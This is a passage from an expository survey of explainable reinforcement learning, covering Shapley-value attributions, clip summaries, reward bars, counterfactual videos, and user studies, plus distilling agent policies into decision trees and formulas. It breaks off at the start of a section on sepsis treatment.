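A single set of attributions is not enough to explain an agent's decision, because a feature can affect the action without affecting the return. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) therefore explain three things separately: the agent's action, the return it can expect from acting that way, and a prediction of that return, made by the agent or an observer. For each, they calculate how it changes when some features are hidden and use the Shapley formula to divide the change among the features.

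In one example, a self-driving car follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. The sign at the first junction shows "right, 10 miles", and the sign at the second shows "left, 2 miles". The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for reaching the destination. Without discounting, the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would also lead to the destination, by an equally long route, but turning right at the second would take the car off the map and end the trip.

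If the whole sign at the first junction is hidden, the car could be at either junction, so it turns right with probability 0.5. Seeing either the direction or the distance identifies the junction and raises the probability to 1. The two features split the increase equally, so each gets 0.25. The return is 8 whichever way the car turns, so neither feature gets any credit for it. An observer who can't see the sign predicts a return of 8.5, the average for the two junctions. Seeing either feature lowers the prediction to 8, so each gets −0.25.

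At the second junction, a car that can't see the sign goes off the map half the time. Its expected return is 4, the average of 9 and −1, and the two features share the difference of 5.

| Sign | Value of each feature for the action | For the return | For the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

The values for the action are the same at both junctions, even though a wrong turn is harmless at the first and ends the trip at the second. The values for the prediction can be just as uninformative. In tic-tac-toe, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the prediction never changes and every square gets a value of zero. When the opponent threatens to complete a line, the values for the return are highest for the opponent's two marks, because the agent has to see them to block the line.

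The distance gets as much credit for the turn as the direction does, even though the car follows only the direction. Conditional Shapley values had the same problem in lending, where they assigned influence to a card limit that the model never used. Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional values because filling in hidden features independently can produce states that don't exist, such as a sign reading "right, 2 miles". Their framework also allows the interventional version, which would give the direction 0.5 and the distance 0.

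In Pong, this choice could determine whether anyone notices the shortcut. The ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always at the same height, so conditional values would split the credit between them about equally, even if the agent used only the paddle. Interventional values could reveal the shortcut, but only because computing them involves testing the network on screens where the paddle and the ball are at different heights, much as the altered games do.

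Like other feature rankings, all of these values cover only the current state, so in the two-step task they would not show the later reward of 10 that makes B the better action.

### The cost of approximating the values

An exact calculation has to average over the game's states for every set of features. A 16-square Minesweeper board has about 175,000 states and 65,536 sets of features, so a single explanation involves more than 11 billion combinations. Beechey and colleagues treat this as about the limit of what is feasible. Explaining the return is harder still, because each combination of a state and a set of hidden features creates a new policy, whose return has to be estimated separately.

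Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the Shapley values instead. To explain actions, they train one network to take a state with some features hidden and predict how likely the agent would be to choose each action from the full state. Several states can look the same when features are hidden, so the network learns the average of the agent's action probabilities over those states, which the Shapley formula needs. A second network learns to output the Shapley values of all the features at once, and a correction makes them add up to the right total. After training, each explanation takes only one pass through the second network.

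The researchers compared the estimates with exact values on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states. For explanations of the return, the average squared error fell below 0.01 at every stage of the calculation. That is a typical error of less than 0.1, which could still be noticeable in a value as small as the car's 0.25.

They also ran the method for actions on versions of Mastermind with 24 to 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. The first network needed between 1.1 and 1.3 million training updates and the second between 0.7 and 0.8 million. Neither number clearly increased as the versions got larger. Exact values can't feasibly be computed for games this large, so nobody can check how accurate the estimates are. The second network's low error shows only that it matches the first network's estimates, which may be wrong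 themselves.

A variant of the method drops the first network and replaces each average with one random sample. On the small version of Mastermind, it halved the training time and was as accurate as training with exact averages. Beechey and Şimşek have not yet tested whether any of these values help people understand an agent, and they consider such user studies essential.

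## Showing people what an agent does: driving and game-playing experiments

Saliency maps and Shapley values cover only the agent's current state. Other methods show behavior over time, using clips of the agent at work, forecasts of its rewards, or footage of what would have happened if it had acted differently. Researchers have tested several of these methods on people, usually by asking which of two agents is better or what an agent is trying to achieve. The researchers know the right answers because they trained the agents themselves.

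### Clips of the moments that matter

Anyone could learn a lot about an agent by watching it for hours, but most of that time would be uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed an algorithm that picks out the states where the agent's choice matters most. It scores the importance of each state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

which is the gap between the agent's best and worst actions. In the first state of the two-step task, the importance is 9 − 1 = 8. A state where every action had a Q-value of 9 would score 0, because nothing would depend on the choice.

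The algorithm runs the agent through 50 games and keeps the five highest-scoring states, leaving a minimum gap between them. It shows each one in a clip of 40 consecutive states, so viewers see what led up to the decision and what happened next. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that state only if the new one scores higher. This makes the summary less likely to contain five versions of the same event.

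Amir and Amir tested the clips on Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. They trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents for each correct choice. Each person saw some pairs in HIGHLIGHTS clips, some in randomly chosen clips, and some in clips from the start of play.

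With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high as with random clips and 12 times as high as with opening clips. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, perhaps because the strongest took more risks early on. HIGHLIGHTS' advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs, but a second study, with 48 people, found an advantage overall. In that study, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped more than the basic version for the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games.

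In the second study, participants chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think they have seen enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

The importance score also depends on the agent's own Q-values. A poorly trained agent may give all its actions similar values in a dangerous state because it has not learned about the danger, and the summary would then omit a state viewers should see. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents can also have similar summaries if they act alike in the most important states, even when one is much better overall. It instead proposes showing the moments where the two agents would act differently.

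### Splitting a Q-value into parts

A clip shows what an agent did and leaves the viewer to guess why. Reward decomposition gives part of the reason by dividing the reward into types, such as progress and collisions, and training a separate Q-value for each. The agent adds them up and takes the action with the highest total. For example, a self-driving car might have these values:

| Action | Progress | Collision risk | Total |
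|---|---|---|---|
| Change lane | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Stay in lane | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The car changes lane because that action totals 5 points, while staying in its lane totals 3. The totals show only the 2-point difference, but the parts show that the car gives up 1 point for collision risk to gain 3 for progress. If the collision risk were −4 instead of −1, changing lane would total 2 and the car would stay in its lane. Researchers usually draw the parts as a bar chart, known as reward bars.

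Reward bars accurately show how the agent chooses, because it adds up these values to decide. But the values are forecasts that can be wrong, and each one combines all the future rewards of its type, so the 6 doesn't show when the car is predicted to make progress. The method also requires a reward that divides into types people understand, and an agent trained from the start with the reward divided this way.

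Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 people with no background in AI. The participants followed an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Each time, they predicted which object it would attack and then saw what it did. After each decision, one group saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

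People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. Across all four groups, reward bars had a significant effect, while the effect of saliency maps was just short of significant. The bars also showed that the agent wrongly predicted heavy penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned its Q-values while still exploring with random actions, some of which hit allies. Only eight people noticed the error, and all of them had seen reward bars.

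The explanations helped much less with predictions. No group was consistently the most accurate, and none improved over time. For three of the 14 decisions, the people who saw both explanations did worst and those who saw neither did best. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. People without explanations could guess this easily, while some of those with both tried to consider everything they had seen. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

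### Reward bars and clips together

Clips show an agent's behavior and reward bars show which rewards drive it, so combining them might work better than using either alone. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 127 people on a highway driving game and 159 on Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers trained agents with different priorities, such as driving fast, changing lanes or keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants had to decide which of two rewards an agent prioritized, or whether it favored neither. They saw states either picked by HIGHLIGHTS or sampled at random, with or without reward bars.

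Reward bars improved accuracy in both games, while HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man. Overall, reward bars worked about as well with random states as with HIGHLIGHTS states. Combining the two methods may have helped when an agent's rewards were close in value. For an agent that earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes, 55 percent of answers were correct with both methods together and 44 percent with reward bars and random states, although a difference that small could be due to chance. People who saw only videos did much worse, at 26 percent with HIGHLIGHTS and 18 percent with random clips.

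The task suited reward bars unusually well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. Participants had to say which reward the agent valued more, and the bars nearly show the answer. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the bars would help someone foresee a crash or decide when to take the wheel. Participants also rated reward bars no higher than the videos, even though they did better with the bars.

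### Showing what another action would have led to

Another way to explain an action is to show people what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduced COViz, which makes a simulated agent take its second-best action and then follow its usual policy, for seven steps in all. A video shows this alternative together with what the agent actually did. In the highway simulation, a red outline representing the alternative moves away from the agent's green car.

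The Q-value of the second-best action is the average return over futures of this kind, and the video shows the start of one such future. In the two-step task, viewers would see that A gives a reward of 1 and then nothing, while B leads to the reward of 10.

The method works only if the paths stay apart. The researchers first tried picking states with a large gap between Q-values, but the agent often went straight back to its original path, and the two videos looked almost the same. They then picked states by comparing where the paths ended:

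importance = | V(end of real path) − V(end of alternative path) |

Here V(s) is the return the agent expects from state s onward.

In two studies, people again judged which of two rewards an agent cared about more. Each of the 115 people in the first study saw one type of explanation, and each of the 49 in the second saw three types in turn. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Explanation | First study | Second study |
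|---|---|---|
| Summary clips only | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either method alone, and COViz and reward bars did not differ significantly. In the second study, participants always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but practice can't explain the same result in the first study. Perhaps the methods work well together because the bars show what the agent expects to gain and the video shows what that looks like on the road. Anderson and colleagues had found that extra information could overwhelm people, so the combination might not have helped.

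The participants did not recognize the improvement. Their confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the types of explanation. When people in the second study ranked the three types, 53 percent put the combination last and 57 percent put COViz alone first, so a developer who chose by user preference would have picked the type that produced the lowest accuracy.

### Confidence without understanding

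Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, called on researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation instead of asking them to rate their confidence or understanding. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, with 100 people and four Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent had learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as fast as possible. Participants saw an explanation of one agent's decision and had to pick that agent's goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

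| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but they did little better than guessing when they used the sentence. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, and only 24 percent of those answers were correct. For every goal, the most common answer based on a saliency map was wrong. People did better than guessing with the reward forecast mainly because they could recognize the agent that tried to lose a life. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so the minus signs identified it.

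The two explanations that cover the future did better than the two that cover only the next action, which makes sense for a question about a long-term goal. However, Towers had helped develop both of the more successful methods, and a sentence that names only the next move gives very little information about the goal. Several participants also found the task or the explanations confusing, and Towers and colleagues did not check whether people were still paying attention later in the survey.

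People can also prefer a fluent written explanation even when it doesn't help them identify an agent more accurately. In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), a language model read text records of 50 episodes of an agent's behavior and summarized its policy. The agents in the user study had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid world. Of 192 participants, 75.5 percent preferred the written summary to HIGHLIGHTS clips. But participants who read text and those who watched clips were about equally accurate at matching a summary to one of three videos of different agents. For one of the three agents, readers were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

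Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons for the agent's behavior. One wrote that it explained turns that looked random in the video. The language model received only a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons it gave were guesses based on behavior, much like a viewer's. Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning agreed with about 82 percent of the points in the summaries. They had watched only videos of the agents, so they could confirm that an agent behaved as described but not why.

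The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is far behind current models. A better model would probably make fewer mistakes about the agent's behavior, but it still couldn't find the agent's reasons in a record that doesn't contain them.

### Explanations while working with an agent

In all these studies, people had time to look at an explanation before they answered. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations in Overcooked-AI, a fast game in which two cooks share a kitchen and make soup. One part of the agent's policy picks a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and another part carries it out. The agent could therefore report its current subtask accurately without a separate model to interpret its behavior.

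Thirty-eight people played four sessions with the agent and received its reports as text, as speech, or not at all. The reports had no significant effect on performance, though a study this small could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Speech significantly weakened people's sense of a bond with the agent, while text did not. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that a voice leads people to expect a real partner, which this agent could not be because it chose its subtask again at every step without planning ahead. The reports also described what the agent was doing but not why. In an earlier Minecraft study they describe, simple status reports helped novices, while explanations made experts perform worse.

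### Explaining a habit instead of a decision

Some problems are visible only across many decisions. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that answers 10 percent of requests with the same song. Any one of those choices may be fine, so there is nothing to explain about a single action. An explanation of the whole policy would be too broad, because it would also cover millions of other songs.

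Their proposal, behavior-explainable reinforcement learning, defines a behavior as a number m(π) computed from the whole policy π. A higher number means that the policy shows the behavior more strongly. To measure tailgating, for example, they take a fixed set of situations in which the car is close behind another and average the probability that it does anything other than slow down:

m(π) = average of [1 − π(slow down | o)] over the close situations o

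If the car slows down with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three such situations, the measure is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.4. The result depends on how well the formula is written. This one also counts a car as tailgating when it changes lanes to get away from the car in front.

The question "why does the car tailgate?" then becomes "why is m(π) high?" Because the situations are fixed, the measure can be computed without running the simulator, and differentiating it shows how each weight in the network affects it. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could use such a measure. The first would look for the training experiences that raised the measure, by checking whether each one pushed the network's weights in a direction that increases tailgating. The second would use Shapley values to divide the measure among the features the car observes, such as the distance to the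 car in front. The third would search for the smallest change to the policy that lowers the measure to a chosen level.

The researchers provide the definition, example measures for fields from robotics to trading, and HighJax, a version of the highway simulator with tools for defining and computing measures. They have not implemented any of these explanation methods. To demonstrate HighJax, they built a collision measure from six hand-picked situations in which the agent's action led to a crash two steps later, and tracked it during training. Late in training, the agent began to drive faster and crash more often. The researchers could already explain this by the rewards, which gave the agent more for speed than it lost in crashes. They leave open whether explanations of behaviors would help people.

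Choosing the situations in which to measure a policy's behavior may be the hardest part. One policy might start to overtake 20 meters behind the car in front and another at 10 meters, so a measure that only uses situations at 20 meters would miss the second policy's overtaking. A policy may also act arbitrarily in situations it never encounters, and including those would distort the measure. Finally, overtaking takes several actions at different moments, so a measure of how likely the car is to pull out would also count cars that never finish overtaking.

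## Controllers rewritten as decision trees and short rules

Researchers can also rewrite a learned policy in a form people can read, such as a decision tree or a formula. The new version can serve as a surrogate model that explains the original, or it can replace it. Facebook tested such a formula on its users to choose the picture quality of their videos.

### A three-number formula at Facebook

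A video player downloads a video in chunks of a few seconds and picks a bitrate for each one. A higher bitrate gives a sharper picture but a larger file. Playback stalls if the player's buffer empties before the next chunk finishes downloading.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to choose the bitrates, using a simulator that replayed more than 100,000 records of network conditions from real viewing sessions. The network received the predicted bandwidth, the amount of video in the buffer and the possible file sizes of the next chunk. Its reward rose with the bitrate and fell with stalls. The researchers repeated the training with different weights on bitrate and stalls, looking for weights that improved on Facebook's existing controller.

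Facebook did not put the network into its players. When the researchers plotted the network's choices, the boundaries between bitrates were almost straight lines, so they replaced it with a formula:

target bitrate = a × predicted bandwidth + b × video in the buffer + c

They set a, b and c to match the network's choices as closely as possible. The player picks the highest available bitrate below the target. If a were 0.6, b 50 and c −100, a predicted bandwidth of 3,000 kilobits per second and 10 seconds of buffered video would give a target of 2,200. A player choosing between 1,850 and 2,850 would pick 1,850.

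In a week-long test with more than 30 million viewing sessions, the formula raised the average bitrate by 1.6 percent and reduced stalls by 0.4 percent compared with Facebook's hand-designed controller. On slow connections, the bitrate rose by 5.9 percent and stalls fell by 2.4 percent. The gains are modest, but the old controller used the same inputs, and people watch millions of hours of video on Facebook every day.

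In simulation, the formula's average stall rate was 0.8 percent worse than that of the network it replaced, and its picture quality was 0.6 percent worse. At the 95th percentile, which reflects the sessions with the most stalling, the stall rate was 8.9 percent worse, so the average greatly understates the harm to viewers who already had the worst experience.

Few policies are close enough to linear for such a short formula to work. A decision tree, the most common kind of surrogate, can apply different rules in different situations.

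### Why a copy drifts off course

The obvious way to copy a policy is behavior cloning, which records the states the policy visits and the actions it takes, then trains a tree to predict the actions. This treats the policy like a loan classifier, even though a controller's mistakes, unlike a classifier's, change the inputs it gets next. A copied video controller that picks too high a bitrate may drain the buffer to a level the original never reached. The records contain no such state, so the copy's next choice may well be wrong too.

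Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much damage this can do. If a copy errs with probability ε in the states the original visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps, because it has T chances to make a first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and 100 steps, the limit is an average of 10 mistakes. If errors had no effect on later states, the average would be 0.1.

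Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It runs the copy, records the action the original would have taken in each state the copy reached, adds these records to the data and trains a new copy on everything. After several rounds, the data include the states that the copy's own mistakes lead to. The expected loss is then roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the copy itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the original takes over afterwards. The value of u is small when the original can recover within a few steps, but if a single mistake ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over behavior cloning disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, no method can prevent errors from compounding, even if it can query the original at any time.

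The worst case doesn't seem typical. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made about 40,000 simplified copies of trained networks. DAgger produced better copies than behavior cloning on both simple control tasks and simulated robots.

### How VIPER decides which mistakes matter

DAgger in its basic form treats all wrong actions as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, show how this can fail with an imaginary corridor. The highest reward is behind a door near the left end, and a slightly smaller reward is at the right end. The best policy goes left and through the door. A copy that always goes left agrees with this policy everywhere except at the door but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees with it almost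 everywhere but earns nearly the maximum.

Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore takes into account how much a wrong action would cost:

1. Run the original policy for several games, and record each state and the action the policy chose.
2. Give each state s the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), which is the gap in expected return between the original's own action and the worst one.
3. Draw a new sample from the records in proportion to these weights, and fit a decision tree to it.
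4. Run the tree, ask the original what it would do in each state the tree reaches, and add the answers to the records.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the tree that performs best in tests.

If the original policy always takes its highest-valued action, the weight is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. Suppose the records contain 900 Pong states in which the ball is far away, each with a weight of 0.1, and 100 in which it is about to pass the paddle, each with a weight of 5. The urgent states are 10 percent of the records but about 85 percent of the new sample, so the tree's accuracy on that sample depends mostly on them.

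The researchers tested VIPER on Atari Pong with a network that won 21–0. The network's input was the screen, while the tree's was a few numbers describing the ball and the player's own paddle. The table shows the size of the smallest tree that reached each score, counting both tests and leaves.

| Score (points won minus points lost) | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
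| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

With VIPER, earning the last point requires a tree six times as large. Other tasks need far smaller or far larger trees. In cart-pole, where a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole, a tree with one test and two leaves got a perfect score. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored 4 percent less than the network.

### What a solver can prove about a tree

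Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly so that they could prove properties of them. A tree divides the possible states into regions and assigns a simple rule to each. If the equations of the environment are known, a solver can combine them with the tree and search for a state that leads to failure.

The researchers used a solver to check a decision tree that VIPER produced for a toy version of Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent. The tree had 31 nodes and a perfect score over 50 test games. The solver checked whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies from its new position, so the paddle never misses, however long the game lasts.

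The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it and lose. The original network did not fail there, although it may have failed in other cases that nobody checked. The researchers added a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in this case, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

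The other proofs are more limited. The researchers had no equations for Atari Pong, so they could only calculate how far a given state could change before the tree chose a different action. For cart-pole, they proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps in a simplified model of the physics. They also wanted a controller that would bring the pole to rest upright, but neither the network nor its tree did so. Both still got perfect scores because the reward only required the pole not to fall. To get a tree that brought the pole to rest, they had to copy a controller from classical control theory instead.

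Proofs about networks take longer than proofs about trees. In the 2018 tests on Atari Pong, a network verifier needed between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for each of four states and failed to finish a fifth within an hour, while verifying the tree took under three seconds per state. Kohler and colleagues found that verification time still grew steeply with the size of the network.

### Trees for computer networks and buildings

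Meng, Wang and colleagues introduced Metis in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019). Metis uses VIPER's weighting to convert controllers for computer networks into decision trees, then prunes them. They applied it to Pensieve, a video controller trained by reinforcement learning. The tree could have up to 1,000 leaves before pruning, but a version with 200 leaves came within 0.6 percent of Pensieve's viewing quality. A tree for AuTO, which schedules traffic in data centers, lost less than 2 percent of AuTO's performance.

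The trees were also much faster. AuTO's neural network took 62 milliseconds per decision, by which time short transfers had finished. The tree was about 27 times as fast, so it could schedule transfers that the network was too slow to handle.

The tree for Pensieve helped explain the original neural network. Every test in the tree's first two layers used the bitrate of the previous chunk, an input that earlier controllers had not emphasized. When the researchers rebuilt the network to feed this input directly into the output, viewing quality rose by 5.1 percent. This suggests that the tree had captured something real about Pensieve, although the new layout could have helped for other reasons.

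The tree also reproduced one of Pensieve's flaws. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best bitrate is always 2,850. Pensieve picked it 0.4 percent of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300, as did the tree. Meng and colleagues then added more examples of the neglected bitrates to the tree's training data. The new tree gave about 1 percent better quality than the original network, but it describes Pensieve less accurately.

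Building control is another common use. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, copied a heat pump controller that uses four inputs: the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature. Their method adds each new test where the tree differs most from the original, so some branches grow deeper than others. They tried trees with 3 to 31 tests in a simulated building. The larger trees came close to the original's reward over two weeks, but the paper shows the remaining loss only in a chart and doesn't give a number.

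Some building controllers are simple enough to describe in a sentence. For example, a small tree in *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) keeps a room at about 21.2°C, just above the 21°C minimum for an occupied house. Other controllers are harder to copy with a tree. In *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centers, a tree for the valves that supply groups of servers did significantly worse than a tree for the unit that distributes the coolant. Sampling the training states uniformly made the result worse still. Existing controllers can also be opaque. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) had no simple description of the battery controller already running in an office building, so they fitted a tree to it.

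Standard simulated tasks show more clearly how much performance a tree can lose. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied ten trained networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table shows the average return for five of them.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −101 | −102 |
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
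| Walking robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The lunar lander's tree did better than its network, perhaps because the network had overfit. The walking robot's return fell by more than half and HalfCheetah's by 44 percent, and the researchers think the limit on leaves is probably the reason. HalfCheetah's tree scored higher than VIPER's did in 2018, but the network it copied was more than twice as good as the one VIPER copied. Small trees may match networks less closely as the networks improve.

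### How large a readable tree can be

No study has established a size at which people can no longer read a tree, and the limit depends on what they want from it. VIPER's 769-node Pong tree has 384 tests but is at most 16 tests deep, so someone could follow any one decision in a minute or two. Understanding the whole policy would mean keeping track of 385 leaves. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that a program can always list the conditions behind a VIPER tree's action, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves. Meng and colleagues show only the top four layers of their 200-leaf tree, which contain at most 15 of its 199 tests.

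Kohler and colleagues measured both kinds of difficulty without human readers. They wrote each policy as plain code, then recorded how long it took to compute one action and how much space the code took up. Trees computed a single action faster than neural networks because each action uses only one path through the tree. But a small network could be shorter to read in full than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Neither type was best on every task. Some fairly simple policies could play Pong from a list of 20 numbers, but none could reach the target score in Seaquest, where the list has 180.

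Ringer and Tokic prune a tree by counting how often the controller visits each part, removing the least-used parts and running the tree again. They keep a cut only if the return stays high enough. This reduced a cart-pole tree to six leaves with no loss of return. On a version of lunar lander, the average return was 237 with 1,024 leaves, 164 with 126 and 206 with 32. Results varied so much between landings that the higher return with 32 leaves than with 126 may be partly luck. The method could remove a branch for a rare emergency if that emergency never came up in the test runs. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that the number of leaves may be a poor measure of readability and that user studies are needed.

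### What changes when the tree takes over

A tree can perform well and still be a wrong explanation of the original network. VIPER gives little weight to states where the choice of action hardly affects the return, so the tree may act differently from the network in those states. In the corridor, for example, a copy that always goes right gets almost as high a return as the best policy but is a false account of it.

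A tree can also use different information from the network it copies. VIPER's Pong tree received no data on the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues found that other networks followed that paddle, and if the original network did too, the tree would still have explained every move in terms of the ball. Similarly, Meng and colleagues point out that a tree cannot faithfully copy a network with a memory if it receives only the current inputs.

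A decision tree that closely copies a neural network can still behave differently. When balancing a pole on a cart, a network can adjust the force smoothly, but an ordinary tree has only as many force levels as it has leaves. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that never holds the pole exactly upright. The pole sways within a small range while the force switches back and forth.

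Deploying the tree instead of the network removes the problem of faithfulness, because the path to a leaf is then how the controller decides. Rudin similarly argues for using readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. But any difference from the network now changes the controller's behavior, as in the losing case in toy Pong, so the tree needs its own tests.

The path also leaves out the purpose of an action. A rule such as "if the buffer is under five seconds, choose the lowest bitrate" doesn't state that the action is meant to prevent a stall. VIPER uses Q-values to train the tree but does not store them there. An engineer can easily supply the missing reason for a video player, but perhaps not for a walking robot.

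Reading every rule doesn't make it easy to foresee the effect of a series of actions. The toy Pong tree had only 15 tests, but the researchers still learned from a solver that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball.

### Training a readable policy directly

Training a readable policy from the start is often harder than copying one from a trained network. Mao and colleagues tried to train a linear policy for Facebook by reinforcement learning, and it did worse than the existing controller. A linear formula copied from a network beat the same controller, so a linear policy was capable of doing better. Mao and colleagues suspect that their training method has trouble finding good settings for such a simple function. Similarly, on cart-pole, a method that refitted a tree throughout training scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs, although VIPER had shown that a tree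 with a single test can score 200.

Trees are awkward to train gradually because a small change to a cut-off point often has no effect on any recorded decision, and then suddenly flips one. Soft trees avoid this by making each test a matter of probability:

p(left) = σ(α(w · x + b))

Here x contains the inputs, w their weights and b the position of the cut-off, while α controls how sharp the test is. Training can now adjust w and b in small steps. Afterwards, researchers convert each soft test into an ordinary one, for instance by keeping only the input with the largest weight. Saulières describes a 2019 method by Silva and colleagues that trains soft trees directly by reinforcement learning. The final trees performed well compared with a neural network, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret. Converting the tests changes the policy, so researchers have to test the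 final tree as well as the soft one.

Direct methods can also find better trees than copying does. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) optimizes the tree directly and shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best balance between size and performance. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) reports readable heating and cooling policies that outperformed the model-based learning methods of the time and that engineers could check before installation.

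For a policy with only a few parameters, Mao and colleagues consider Bayesian optimization more practical than reinforcement learning. Bayesian optimization tries some settings, uses the results to estimate which others look promising, and tries those next. Facebook could perhaps have tuned its three numbers this way without training a network, but the researchers chose a linear formula only after seeing that the network's decisions were nearly linear.

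## Sepsis treatment policies learned from hospital records

A hospital can't let an agent try out drug doses on patients to see who survives. Researchers therefore train treatment policies on records of what doctors did, and they usually have to judge the policies from records too. Facebook, by contrast, could test its video formula on millions of viewers because a bad choice caused only a stall or a blurry picture.

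Much of this work is on sepsis, in which a severe infection causes life-threatening organ failure. Besides treating the infection, doctors support the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can be fatal, and nobody knows the best doses for a given patient. As a result, doctors' choices vary widely, so the records include the outcomes of similar patients who got different treatments.

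### Learning from a fixed record

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use a typical setup that divides each hospital stay into equal time steps. The state summarizes the patient's measurements so far, and the action is one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The reward is 100 at the end if the patient survives and 0 otherwise.

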